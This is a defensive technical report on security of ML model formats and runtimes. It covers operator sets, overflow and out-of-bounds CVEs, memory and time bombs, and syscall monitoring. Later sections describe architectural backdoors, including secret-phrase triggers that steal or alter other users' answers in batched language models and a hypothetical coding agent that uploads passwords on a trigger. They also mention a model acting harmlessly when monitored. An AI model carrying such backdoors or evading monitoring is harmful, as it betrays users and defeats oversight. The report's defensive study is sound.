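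Runtimes sometimes add operators before the standard does. According to its release notes, ONNX Runtime added linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, in version 1.25.1 on 27 April 2026 to support Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The latest release of the ONNX standard was then 1.21.0, and linear attention joined the standard in 1.22.0. Microsoft's GELU operator also came before the standard one, and ONNX Runtime's *ONNX Gelu Op in Opset 20* describes reorganising the code so that both could work. Until the standard includes an operator, people who want the fast version have to accept one from outside the standard, so a host that allows only standard operators will get fast versions later than a host that allows others.

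ONNX does not aim to include every possible operator, so the standard will always have gaps. Large operators are also harder to specify. Version 1.22.0 corrected the point at which `Attention` limits extreme scores, and swapped the meanings of two of its settings, which could break existing models. These mistakes did not involve I/O, but they show that reviewers can overlook details in an operator that combines many steps.

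WebNN has changed slowly too. W3C lists a third wave of operators, meant to improve support for transformers, among the changes between April 2024 and January 2026. In the meantime, a developer can often build a missing layer from existing operators. W3C gives the example of a developer who needs the activation functions LeakyReLU and ELU. For a positive slope below one, LeakyReLU is the larger of x and the slope times x, which takes two operators.

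After a standard adds an operator, each runtime still has to implement it. On ONNX's scoreboard for early May 2026, ONNX Runtime supports 187 of 201 operators, OpenVINO 178 and tract 109. They scored 85%, 76% and 33% on the project's unit tests. These numbers don't measure the share of real models that work. A runtime could lack dozens of obscure operators and still run nearly every popular model, or support all 201 and fail on one number type, as with Gemma. The scoreboard also doesn't cover models that fail earlier, during export.

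### Ways to add an operation

There are at least five ways to extend a graph language, and they differ in what they do to the argument that a model can't perform I/O:

| Method | Who adds it | Does the argument survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Compose existing operators | The model's author | Yes, unchanged |
| Revise the standard | The standards body | Yes, if someone reviews each new operator |
| Install a native custom operator | Any developer whose library the host installs | No, unless someone reviews the native code |
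| Let the host grant an operator | The host's developer | Only in part: the model gets the access that the host grants |
| Include a kernel in a confined language | The model's author | Yes, if every program in the language is free of side effects |

Composing new operators from existing ones should be the default way to extend the set. ONNX functions, WebNN's smaller operators and PFA's library functions all allow this, and nobody has to approve the result. Composition is also the best fallback for the other methods, because a runtime that lacks a fast version of an operator can run the composed version.

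Operators granted by the host can be fairly safe if they are narrow. If a shop's model needs current prices, the host could offer an operator that reads any table from a given path, or one that takes a product number and returns the price. A malicious model could use the first operator to read private files, but the second would at worst reveal prices. The host should also grant the operator only to the model that needs it. Even then, the model isn't strictly side-effect-free, since the same product number can return different prices on different days. If the host knows in advance which products matter, it can look up the prices itself and pass them in as a tensor.

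The most interesting option for new kernels is to write them in a confined language. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can reach anything else only through what the host passes to it. A host that passes in only the input data can therefore run an untrusted operator without giving it access to files or the network. Programs in WGSL, the language used to program graphics processors from web pages, can likewise exchange data only through the buffers and images that the page attaches.

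With such kernels the set of operators is no longer fixed, so the first two premises of the argument have to change. Instead of reviewing every operator, somebody has to show that every program in the language turns input buffers into output buffers and does nothing else. The proof for whole graphs then works as before. The host also has to clear the kernel's memory between calls so that the kernel can't keep state.

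WebAssembly usually runs on the CPU, so it suits a tokenizer or an image decoder better than an attention kernel, which needs something like WGSL. Both languages require a compiler that can handle hostile programs, so bugs in the runtime become a greater concern. Web developers could add operators in either language without any change to WebNN. W3C describes frameworks that go through a model one operator at a time and use WebNN for the ones that need the most computation, such as matrix multiplication. Such a framework could run a missing operator in WebAssembly or WGSL.

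### StableHLO and JAX: a closed set with an open operator

StableHLO is a language of about 100 operations used to pass models from frameworks such as JAX to compilers. An early version of OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* called these operations a "closed set", but several of them move data into or out of the program. A program can exchange data with other StableHLO processes through channels, read from a stream called the infeed and write to another called the outfeed. The software that runs the program determines where those streams lead. The specification also noted that real programs contained operations it didn't describe, which the developers planned either to adopt or to ban.

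The operator that most weakens the restriction is `custom_call`, which calls an outside function by name. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* explains that developers can connect the name to any C++ function with suitable inputs and outputs. The file can also pass numbers and text to the function as settings. Even a custom call for a GPU runs a function on the CPU, which then starts the work on the GPU. That function can therefore do anything else that the host program can do.

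A custom call's `has_side_effect` setting only gives information to the compiler, so it does not supply the field that ONNX's operator definitions lack. According to NVIDIA's documentation for Warp, a library for writing GPU programs in Python, a call with the setting true runs even when nothing uses its outputs. If the setting is false, a compiler may remove an unused call. An attacker could mark a function that writes files as having no side effects, then use its output somewhere in the graph so that the compiler keeps it.

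JAX exports a function as StableHLO with some information about how to call it. JAX's documentation warns that the exported file must come from a trusted source, because running it "may execute any custom call registered in the jaxlib", JAX's compiled library. According to TensorFlow's security policy, compiling a model through the entry points recommended for JAX should be safe. The danger is therefore mainly in running the compiled model, and it depends on which functions the library contains. JAX uses custom calls for some linear algebra, for notes about how to divide work among processors, and for kernels written in Pallas, its kernel language.

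JAX's exporter checks custom calls for compatibility, and its documentation calls this a safety check. JAX guarantees that certain custom calls will keep working in later versions, and the exporter refuses to save a function that uses any others. The author can switch the check off for one call or for all of them. Because the check runs on the author's computer, it wouldn't protect the recipient from a malicious author even if it couldn't be switched off.

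A recipient who wants protection has to inspect the StableHLO after loading the file and before running it. The host could reject infeeds, outfeeds, channels and any custom call not on a short, reviewed list. Rejecting all custom calls would also block some harmless models. For example, when an exported function accepts inputs of varying size, JAX uses a custom call named `shape_assertion` to check that the sizes are valid.

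JAX's compatibility guarantee for exported files also covers only versions up to six months newer than the one that created the file, or up to three weeks older. To keep files compatible with those older versions, the exporter does not use a new custom call for the first three weeks. Someone who wants to run a model several years from now may have to export it again, which requires the original program.

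### torch.export and its three sizes of operator set

PyTorch currently uses `torch.export` to save a model as a graph, which has three versions (*torch.export*, 2025). The default version can use any of about 3,000 operators, including some that change existing tensors. The second, for inference, replaces those changes with operators that return new tensors, and allows about 2,000 operators. The third, Core ATen, breaks the model down further, using a set of about 180 operators.

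The inference version is "purely functional", but that doesn't make it safe. PyTorch calls an operator functional if it neither changes its inputs nor returns a tensor that shares their memory. TorchScript's `from_file`, which reads a file into a new tensor, would meet this definition. Each PyTorch operator has a machine-readable mark showing whether it changes a tensor, but a host can't use that mark to find operators that read files.

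Core ATen is a much better basis for a restricted format. The full list in PyTorch's *IRs* (2022) contains arithmetic, comparisons, sorting, reshaping, neural-network layers and random numbers, but nothing that takes a file name or network address. It also includes operators that compute gradients for several kinds of layer, so it can express a good deal of training. *IRs* says that the set has no operators that change a tensor in place or write to one supplied by the caller, but the list includes `resize_` and `atan2.out`, which do. Neither gives access to files, but a host that wanted a strict guarantee would have to leave them out.

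The small set also doesn't restrict an attacker by itself, because exported graphs may contain custom operators and whoever exports the graph decides whether to reduce it to Core ATen before saving it. A host that wants the protection has to check every operator in the loaded graph against its own list of allowed operators. With 180 entries, that list is short enough for a person to review.

PyTorch's `torch.export` stops with an error when it meets code that it can't turn into a graph, which suits a restricted format well. The author then has to rewrite the code, which is annoying. For example, a branch that depends on a tensor's values needs a special branching operator. `torch.compile`, PyTorch's tool for speeding up models, lets ordinary Python run such code instead, but a file that could fall back on Python would need to include Python code.

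The smallest operator set hides the larger structure of a model. Core ATen has GELU but no Swish, which becomes a sigmoid and a multiplication. It also has no single operator for attention, so a runtime has to detect the attention pattern before it can use its fast kernel. A host could avoid this by accepting the Core ATen operators plus a few large ones it has reviewed, such as attention. Each addition lengthens the review, but a fused attention operator needs no more access to the outside world than the matrix multiplications it replaces.

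## Harm that remains when a model cannot do I/O

A graph made entirely of reviewed operators, none of which can open a file or a network connection, can still harm the people who run it. Its author can exploit a bug in the runtime, use up the computer's memory or build in wrong answers for certain inputs. On a shared server, the graph can also leak one customer's data to another.

### How a wrong size can lead to code execution

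A runtime calculates how much memory a tensor needs by multiplying its dimensions together and then by the number of bytes per entry. If the result is too small, an operator that fills the tensor will write into neighbouring memory, which may contain the address of code that the program will run later. An attacker who can overwrite that address may be able to make the program run other instructions, which would have all the host program's permissions and would not be restricted by the graph language.

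Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026), in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, describe such a flaw in ExecuTorch, PyTorch's runtime for phones and other small devices. A model file could declare a tensor of 2⁶² numbers with four bytes each. This tensor needs 2⁶⁴ bytes, but a 64-bit calculation can't hold 2⁶⁴ and wraps round to 0. ExecuTorch then checked whether 0 bytes would fit in the memory set aside for the tensor, so the check always passed. A standard operator that sets every entry to the same value, which the attacker chooses, still tried to fill all 2⁶² entries and wrote far past the end of that memory. The reviewers' test file only crashed ExecuTorch, but they thought a more carefully made file might run code.

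The safetensors reader made nearly the same miscalculation in 2023, but Rust limited the damage to a crash. ExecuTorch uses C++, which has no such protection.

Loaders can make a similar mistake with an offset, the position where a tensor's data starts. One of ExecuTorch's loaders added the offset to the size of the data and checked that the sum was no larger than the file's size. If the offset was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped round to a small number and passed the check, so the loader read memory outside the file's data. A safe loader avoids overflow by first checking that the offset is no larger than the file's size, and then that the size of the data is no larger than the space left after the offset.

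Cygan and colleagues at Trail of Bits spent nine engineer-weeks reviewing ExecuTorch in January and February 2026. They reported 42 problems, eight of them of high severity, and attributed 32 to weak or missing checks on data. One problem made a matrix multiplication operator for a particular family of processors write one number past the end of its memory, even when the model was harmless. The reviewers are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain, and they advise developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the checks are much better. A fairly simple test that fed ExecuTorch malformed files uncovered many of the flaws, so an attacker could probably find some the same way.

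### Memory errors in other runtimes

GGUF files contain no graph, but software that opens them has had the same problem. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, reports that llama.cpp could calculate a size of 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes). A malicious file could then overwrite memory and possibly run code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*, another overflow let an attacker use a GGUF file to write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of a block of memory. llama.cpp's developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file, but the fix was incomplete.

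A model can also do harm by reading memory outside a tensor. ONNX's `ArrayFeatureExtractor` operator picks entries from a tensor by their positions. ONNX Runtime's *Fix out-of-bounds read vulnerability in ArrayFeatureExtractor* explains that the runtime rejected positions that were too large but accepted negative ones. Position −10 therefore returned whatever the program had stored in memory before the tensor. The security company Aikido (2026) lists 1.24.2 as the first fixed version. In the reported example, the position came from the user's input, but a model's author could store it in the file as a constant, and the model would leak a little of the host program's memory in its outputs.

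Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a more serious flaw. TensorRT copied data from an ONNX file into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking the data's length, which could let an attacker run code through the file. NVIDIA has released an update. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42627* reports a milder flaw in Arm NN, a runtime separate from LiteRT that also opens LiteRT files. A malformed file could make Arm NN miscalculate a dimension and crash.

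These flaws are less useful to an attacker than pickle. A malicious pickle works on every version of Python because it uses an intended feature, while a memory exploit works only if the victim still runs a version of the software with a particular bug. Developers can also fix the bug without breaking harmless models.

A graph language with fixed shapes makes some of these bugs easier to prevent. A single checker can compute the size of every tensor with arithmetic that detects overflow, and reject the file before any operator runs. This works only if the rest of the runtime uses the checker's results. In ExecuTorch, developers could switch off the check on a file's structure when they compiled the program. The code that passes models to XNNPACK, a library of fast operators, skipped that check.

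### Small graphs that use up memory or time

A file can be valid in every respect and still be too expensive to run. ONNX's `Concat` operator joins tensors end to end. Suppose a graph starts with a single four-byte number, joins it to itself, and repeats this with each result. After 40 nodes, the tensor has 2⁴⁰ entries and takes up

4 × 2⁴⁰ ≈ 4.4 trillion bytes, or 4.4 TB.

The file needs only a few kilobytes to describe this. None of the sizes overflows, so a check for overflow would not reject it.

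Loops can use up time in the same way. ONNX stores the maximum number of passes through a loop as a 64-bit number, which can be as large as 9.2 × 10¹⁸. At a billion passes per second, that would take 292 years. A model's author can also leave out the maximum and give the loop a condition that never fails.

WebNN has no loops, but a WebNN graph can still run for a long time. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2 × 10¹² additions and multiplications. At a trillion of these per second, a chain of 1,000 such multiplications would take more than half an hour.

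Several programs have lacked limits on memory or time. ExecuTorch files contain a list of instructions, including a jump, and Cygan and colleagues found that a malicious file could use the jump to loop forever and drain a device's battery. ExecuTorch's example program also tried to reserve as much memory as the file specified, which could be 177 GB or 16 exabytes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0897* (2026) reports a similar flaw in Keras, where a file could exhaust the computer's memory by declaring an extremely large shape for its weights.

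A runtime or host program can set several limits:

- *A memory budget.* If all shapes are fixed, the host can add up the tensors that must exist at the same time and refuse the graph before it runs. If a shape depends on the data, the runtime has to check each tensor when it creates it.
- *A maximum number of steps.* Cygan and colleagues recommend this for ExecuTorch. It stops endless loops, but a single step can be a huge matrix multiplication, so a host also needs a time limit.
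- *A separate process.* The operating system can cap the memory and processor time of the process that runs the model, and stop it without stopping the host program.

The time limit has to cover loading too, because Cygan and colleagues also found an endless loop in code that optimises a graph before running it. On a laptop, these attacks are usually just a nuisance, since the user can close the program. They matter more on a server, where one customer's model could stop everyone else's from running.

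### Backdoors in the structure of the graph

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's answers when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Most backdoors are in the weights. An attacker can put one there by adding mislabelled examples to the training data, and a user who retrains the model on other data can often weaken or remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can put the backdoor in the graph instead, where retraining doesn't remove it.

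They demonstrated this with image classifiers, adding a connection from the original image to a later layer of the network. On this connection they put a detector made of ordinary arithmetic. In its simplest version, it replaces each pixel value x, which runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, with

(eˣ − 1)¹⁰.

A white pixel becomes about 224, a fairly bright pixel (x = 0.5) becomes 0.013, and a mid-grey pixel (x = 0) becomes 0, so the detector ignores nearly everything except white. The final version does something similar for black, averages both results over 3-by-3 patches and multiplies them. The product is large only where white and black pixels are close together, as in a tiny checkerboard. The network adds the product to its intermediate results, which has almost no effect on a normal image but outweighs everything else when the trigger is present.

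They compared this with two backdoors in the weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. For each method, they trained 50 models and kept the best one, as an attacker might:

| Backdoor | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| In the weights, through altered training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| In the weights, edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
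| In the graph | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would achieve 10%. So far the graph backdoor has no advantage over altered training data. The researchers then threw away all the weights and trained the same networks from scratch to recognise celebrities' faces. Both weight backdoors disappeared, but the graph backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. In their examples, the trigger made the network identify every face as Will Smith.

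Retraining fails because the detector has no weights to adjust. The detector also hardly ever reacts to ordinary images, so retraining does not teach the rest of the network to compensate.

An attacker using this backdoor can make the model wrong but can't choose the wrong answer in advance. The backdoor also needs a path from the input to the output with no learned weights that could cancel it, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any graph that has one. A program could look for such paths in an ONNX file, but this may not be enough, because later researchers found ways to build a much wider range of backdoors. Defences are also hard to compare because, according to the 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, no mainstream benchmark includes detailed labels for this kind of backdoor.

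A ban on I/O does not prevent a backdoor in the model's graph, because the backdoor can be built from exponentials, averages and multiplication, which belong in any reasonable operator set. A weights-only file is safer in this respect if the graph comes from a library the user trusts, but its weights can still contain a backdoor.

### Graphs that mix up users' data

Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. The server stacks the inputs into one tensor, runs the graph once and sends each user their part of the output. A graph with no side effects can still copy numbers from one user's input into another user's output.

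Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built backdoors that do this in language models. The attacker supplies the graph and later sends a request to the server like any other customer. A few extra operators check whether the request begins with a secret phrase. If it does, the backdoor can attack another user in the same batch in one of these ways:

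- *Get* sends the victim's answer to the attacker.
- *Set* replaces the victim's answer with the attacker's.
- *Steer* pushes the model's internal values in a chosen direction, for example to make it refuse a request or repeat the victim's question.

Get and set always work once the phrase is present, because they only copy memory. Steering is less reliable. When the researchers tried to make models repeat the user's question, steering with the best choice of layer worked for 88% of questions with Gemma-2B, 100% with Qwen2-VL-2B and 99% with Apertus-8B. Without the backdoor, the models repeated the question 5% to 8% of the time. One choice of layers had no effect on Gemma, but an attacker can test every choice before publishing the model.

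The attacker can't choose who else is in the batch, so it is hard to spy on a particular person. Besides supplying the malicious file assumed so far, the attacker has to be able to use the server. For a public service, that may just mean opening an account.

### Tracking whose data reaches each output

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove a graph keeps users apart. It gives each user a number and attaches two labels to every entry of every tensor: the lowest and the highest number of any user whose data might have influenced it. When an operator combines entries, the result gets the lower of the low labels and the higher of the high labels. Weights have a neutral label that doesn't change the others. For a batch of two users, the labels might be:

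| Operation | User 1's row | User 2's row |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inputs | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Multiply each row by the weights | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Add the bias to each row | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Divide by the largest number in the batch | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The division mixes the rows, because the largest number could have come from either user. Once the two labels differ, they can never become equal, since the low label can only fall and the high label can only rise. Further processing in a malicious graph therefore can't remove the evidence of mixing. If both labels on every output match that output's user, the users' data has stayed separate.

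The researchers tried the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, which could happen if, for example, a file's tensor sizes were not fixed or it had an operator for which the checker had no rule.

The leaks came from a standard operator, `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, which helps speed up a model by rounding its numbers to 256 levels. The operator spaces the levels evenly across the range of numbers in the whole batch. If all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the levels are about 0.004 apart, and one user's 0.3 stays close to 0.3. If another user's data contains a 100, the levels are about 0.39 apart, and the 0.3 becomes 0.39. Users can therefore slightly affect one another's answers. Küchler and colleagues describe these leaks as unintended and potentially difficult to exploit.

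The checker shows how a restricted language can help even against attacks that need no I/O. Data can take so many routes through an ordinary program that tools of this kind usually find possible leaks but cannot prove there are none. A graph with fixed shapes is simple enough for a proof. Checking even the most complex model took less than 30 minutes, and a server has to do it only once for each set of input sizes it uses.

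The proof doesn't cover timing, or faults in the server and the compiler. It also wouldn't detect a checkerboard backdoor, because each user's answer may depend on that user's own input in any way. A server that can't prove a graph safe can still avoid mixing by running each user's request separately, which is slower.

### When the host program acts on the output

The damage a rigged answer can do depends mostly on the host program. The botanist's app reads three scores from the iris network and shows one of three names, so a malicious network can only make it mislabel flowers.

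A coding agent is a host that gives a language model a task, receives text and runs parts of that text as commands on the user's computer. An attacker could train the model to write normal commands for most projects but add one that uploads the user's passwords when a particular company's name appears. The model's graph could still satisfy all five premises, since it only returns numbers that stand for pieces of text. The agent does the I/O with the user's permissions, so the user is no better off than with a malicious pickle.

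In the GGUF campaign that Düzgün found, the user still had to copy and run the attacker's command, but an agent can run such a command itself.

Stricter checks on the model file can't solve this, because a file format can restrict what the graph does but not what other software does with the results. The host needs its own restrictions, such as a short list of actions that the model may request, each with narrow arguments. If a model only needs to run a project's tests, the agent can offer only that action, not a command line. If the agent needs a command line, it can run the commands in a sandbox with a copy of the project but no passwords or network access.

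A milder form of the same problem arises whenever a program uses a model's output without checking it. For example, a host that uses output text as a file name restores some of the access that the format removed.

### How little I/O ordinary models need

Digregorio and colleagues provide the best evidence about what models need from the operating system. They built the lists of expected interactions for MOAT, their system-call monitor, by observing 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and manually examining each new kind of interaction.

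For loading a PyTorch model, the list allows the process to:

- read files in the Python installation and the model's own folder
- write to PyTorch's temporary files
- print messages
- check the time and change its own settings.

The Keras list also includes reading information about the computer's memory and running a small program that reports the system type. A process running a TensorFlow model may read details of the processor. The lists for loading PyTorch and Keras models, and for running Keras and TensorFlow models, include no network access. Nearly everything on these lists serves the framework, and the main exception is reading the model's own folder.

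Digregorio and colleagues tested MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks, and it detected all of them. Of these, 23 were based on published vulnerabilities, four were the TensorAbuse attacks, and four used Keras's `TFSMLayer`, whose weakness the researchers had noticed while monitoring harmless models. They also compared MOAT with five other tools on 334 pickle-based models, 59 of which they classed as malicious. One of these tools, ModelTracer, also monitors models as they load, but it checks for a few suspicious actions instead of comparing every action with a list of expected ones.

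| Tool | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| MOAT | 0% | 0% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 42.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% |

ModelTracer's approach is in effect a block-list, which helps to explain why it missed so many attacks.

MOAT's perfect score depends partly on how Digregorio and colleagues define an attack. They reclassified 21 models that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, 18 of which did little more than print a message. With the earlier labels, MOAT missed 21 of 80, or 26%. The new labels are reasonable for a study of harm to the computer, since printing a message doesn't harm it.

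MOAT scanned 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which were malicious. Nobody inspected the rest, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. A malicious model could also act harmlessly whenever it detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues know of no real model that does this, but MOAT has no defence against one.

The scan is still good evidence that models need very little I/O. More than 99.9% of these files loaded without doing anything outside the short lists, although many were in formats that let them run any program. A ban on I/O during loading would have barely affected the people who made them. The evidence about inference is weaker because the scan covered only loading and left out models that needed extra libraries. In the 334-model comparison, the researchers installed ten such libraries and didn't have to change the lists.

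### Sandboxes and restricted languages together

MOAT only records violations, whereas a sandbox blocks them. Both work at the boundary between the program and the operating system, so they can handle any file format and previously unseen attacks. A restricted language works earlier, when the loader accepts or rejects the file.

| | Restricted graph language | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|
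| Main cost | Some models need rewriting or run slowly | Each host needs a suitable policy |
| Blocks a request for a private file | Yes, before the model runs | Yes, if the policy excludes that file |
| Contains a memory exploit | No | Usually |
| Prevents rigged answers | No | No |
| Typical failure | A reviewer misses a dangerous operator, or the runtime has a bug | The policy allows too much, or the operating system has a bug |

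A policy can take little work to write and add little delay. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst could add a new framework to MOAT in one or two working days. On a laptop, MOAT's tracing added at most about three seconds, and preparation added up to about two more. A sandbox also helps someone who has to open existing pickle files, whereas a strict graph language would reject them.

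However, a sandbox protects only what is outside it. The `ArrayFeatureExtractor` bug exposed memory already belonging to the host program and returned it as ordinary output, without opening a file. If that memory held another customer's data, a sandbox around the whole program would not have protected it. A host can reduce this risk by running each customer's model in its own process and passing in only that customer's inputs.

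A restricted language also allows a stricter sandbox. Linux has a filter called seccomp that can block system calls, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that it has difficulty telling files apart, which is a serious drawback for frameworks that need to open some files while a model loads or runs. A side-effect-free graph doesn't need to open files, so the host can read the model file, pass its contents to the runtime, and then have seccomp block all access to files and the network.

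The host has to prepare the runtime first because many frameworks load some of their components only when needed. A model that runs on a graphics processor also needs access to the processor's driver, which is complicated and may have bugs of its own. Even so, an attacker would need one bug to take control of the runtime and another, in the driver or the operating system, to reach the user's files.
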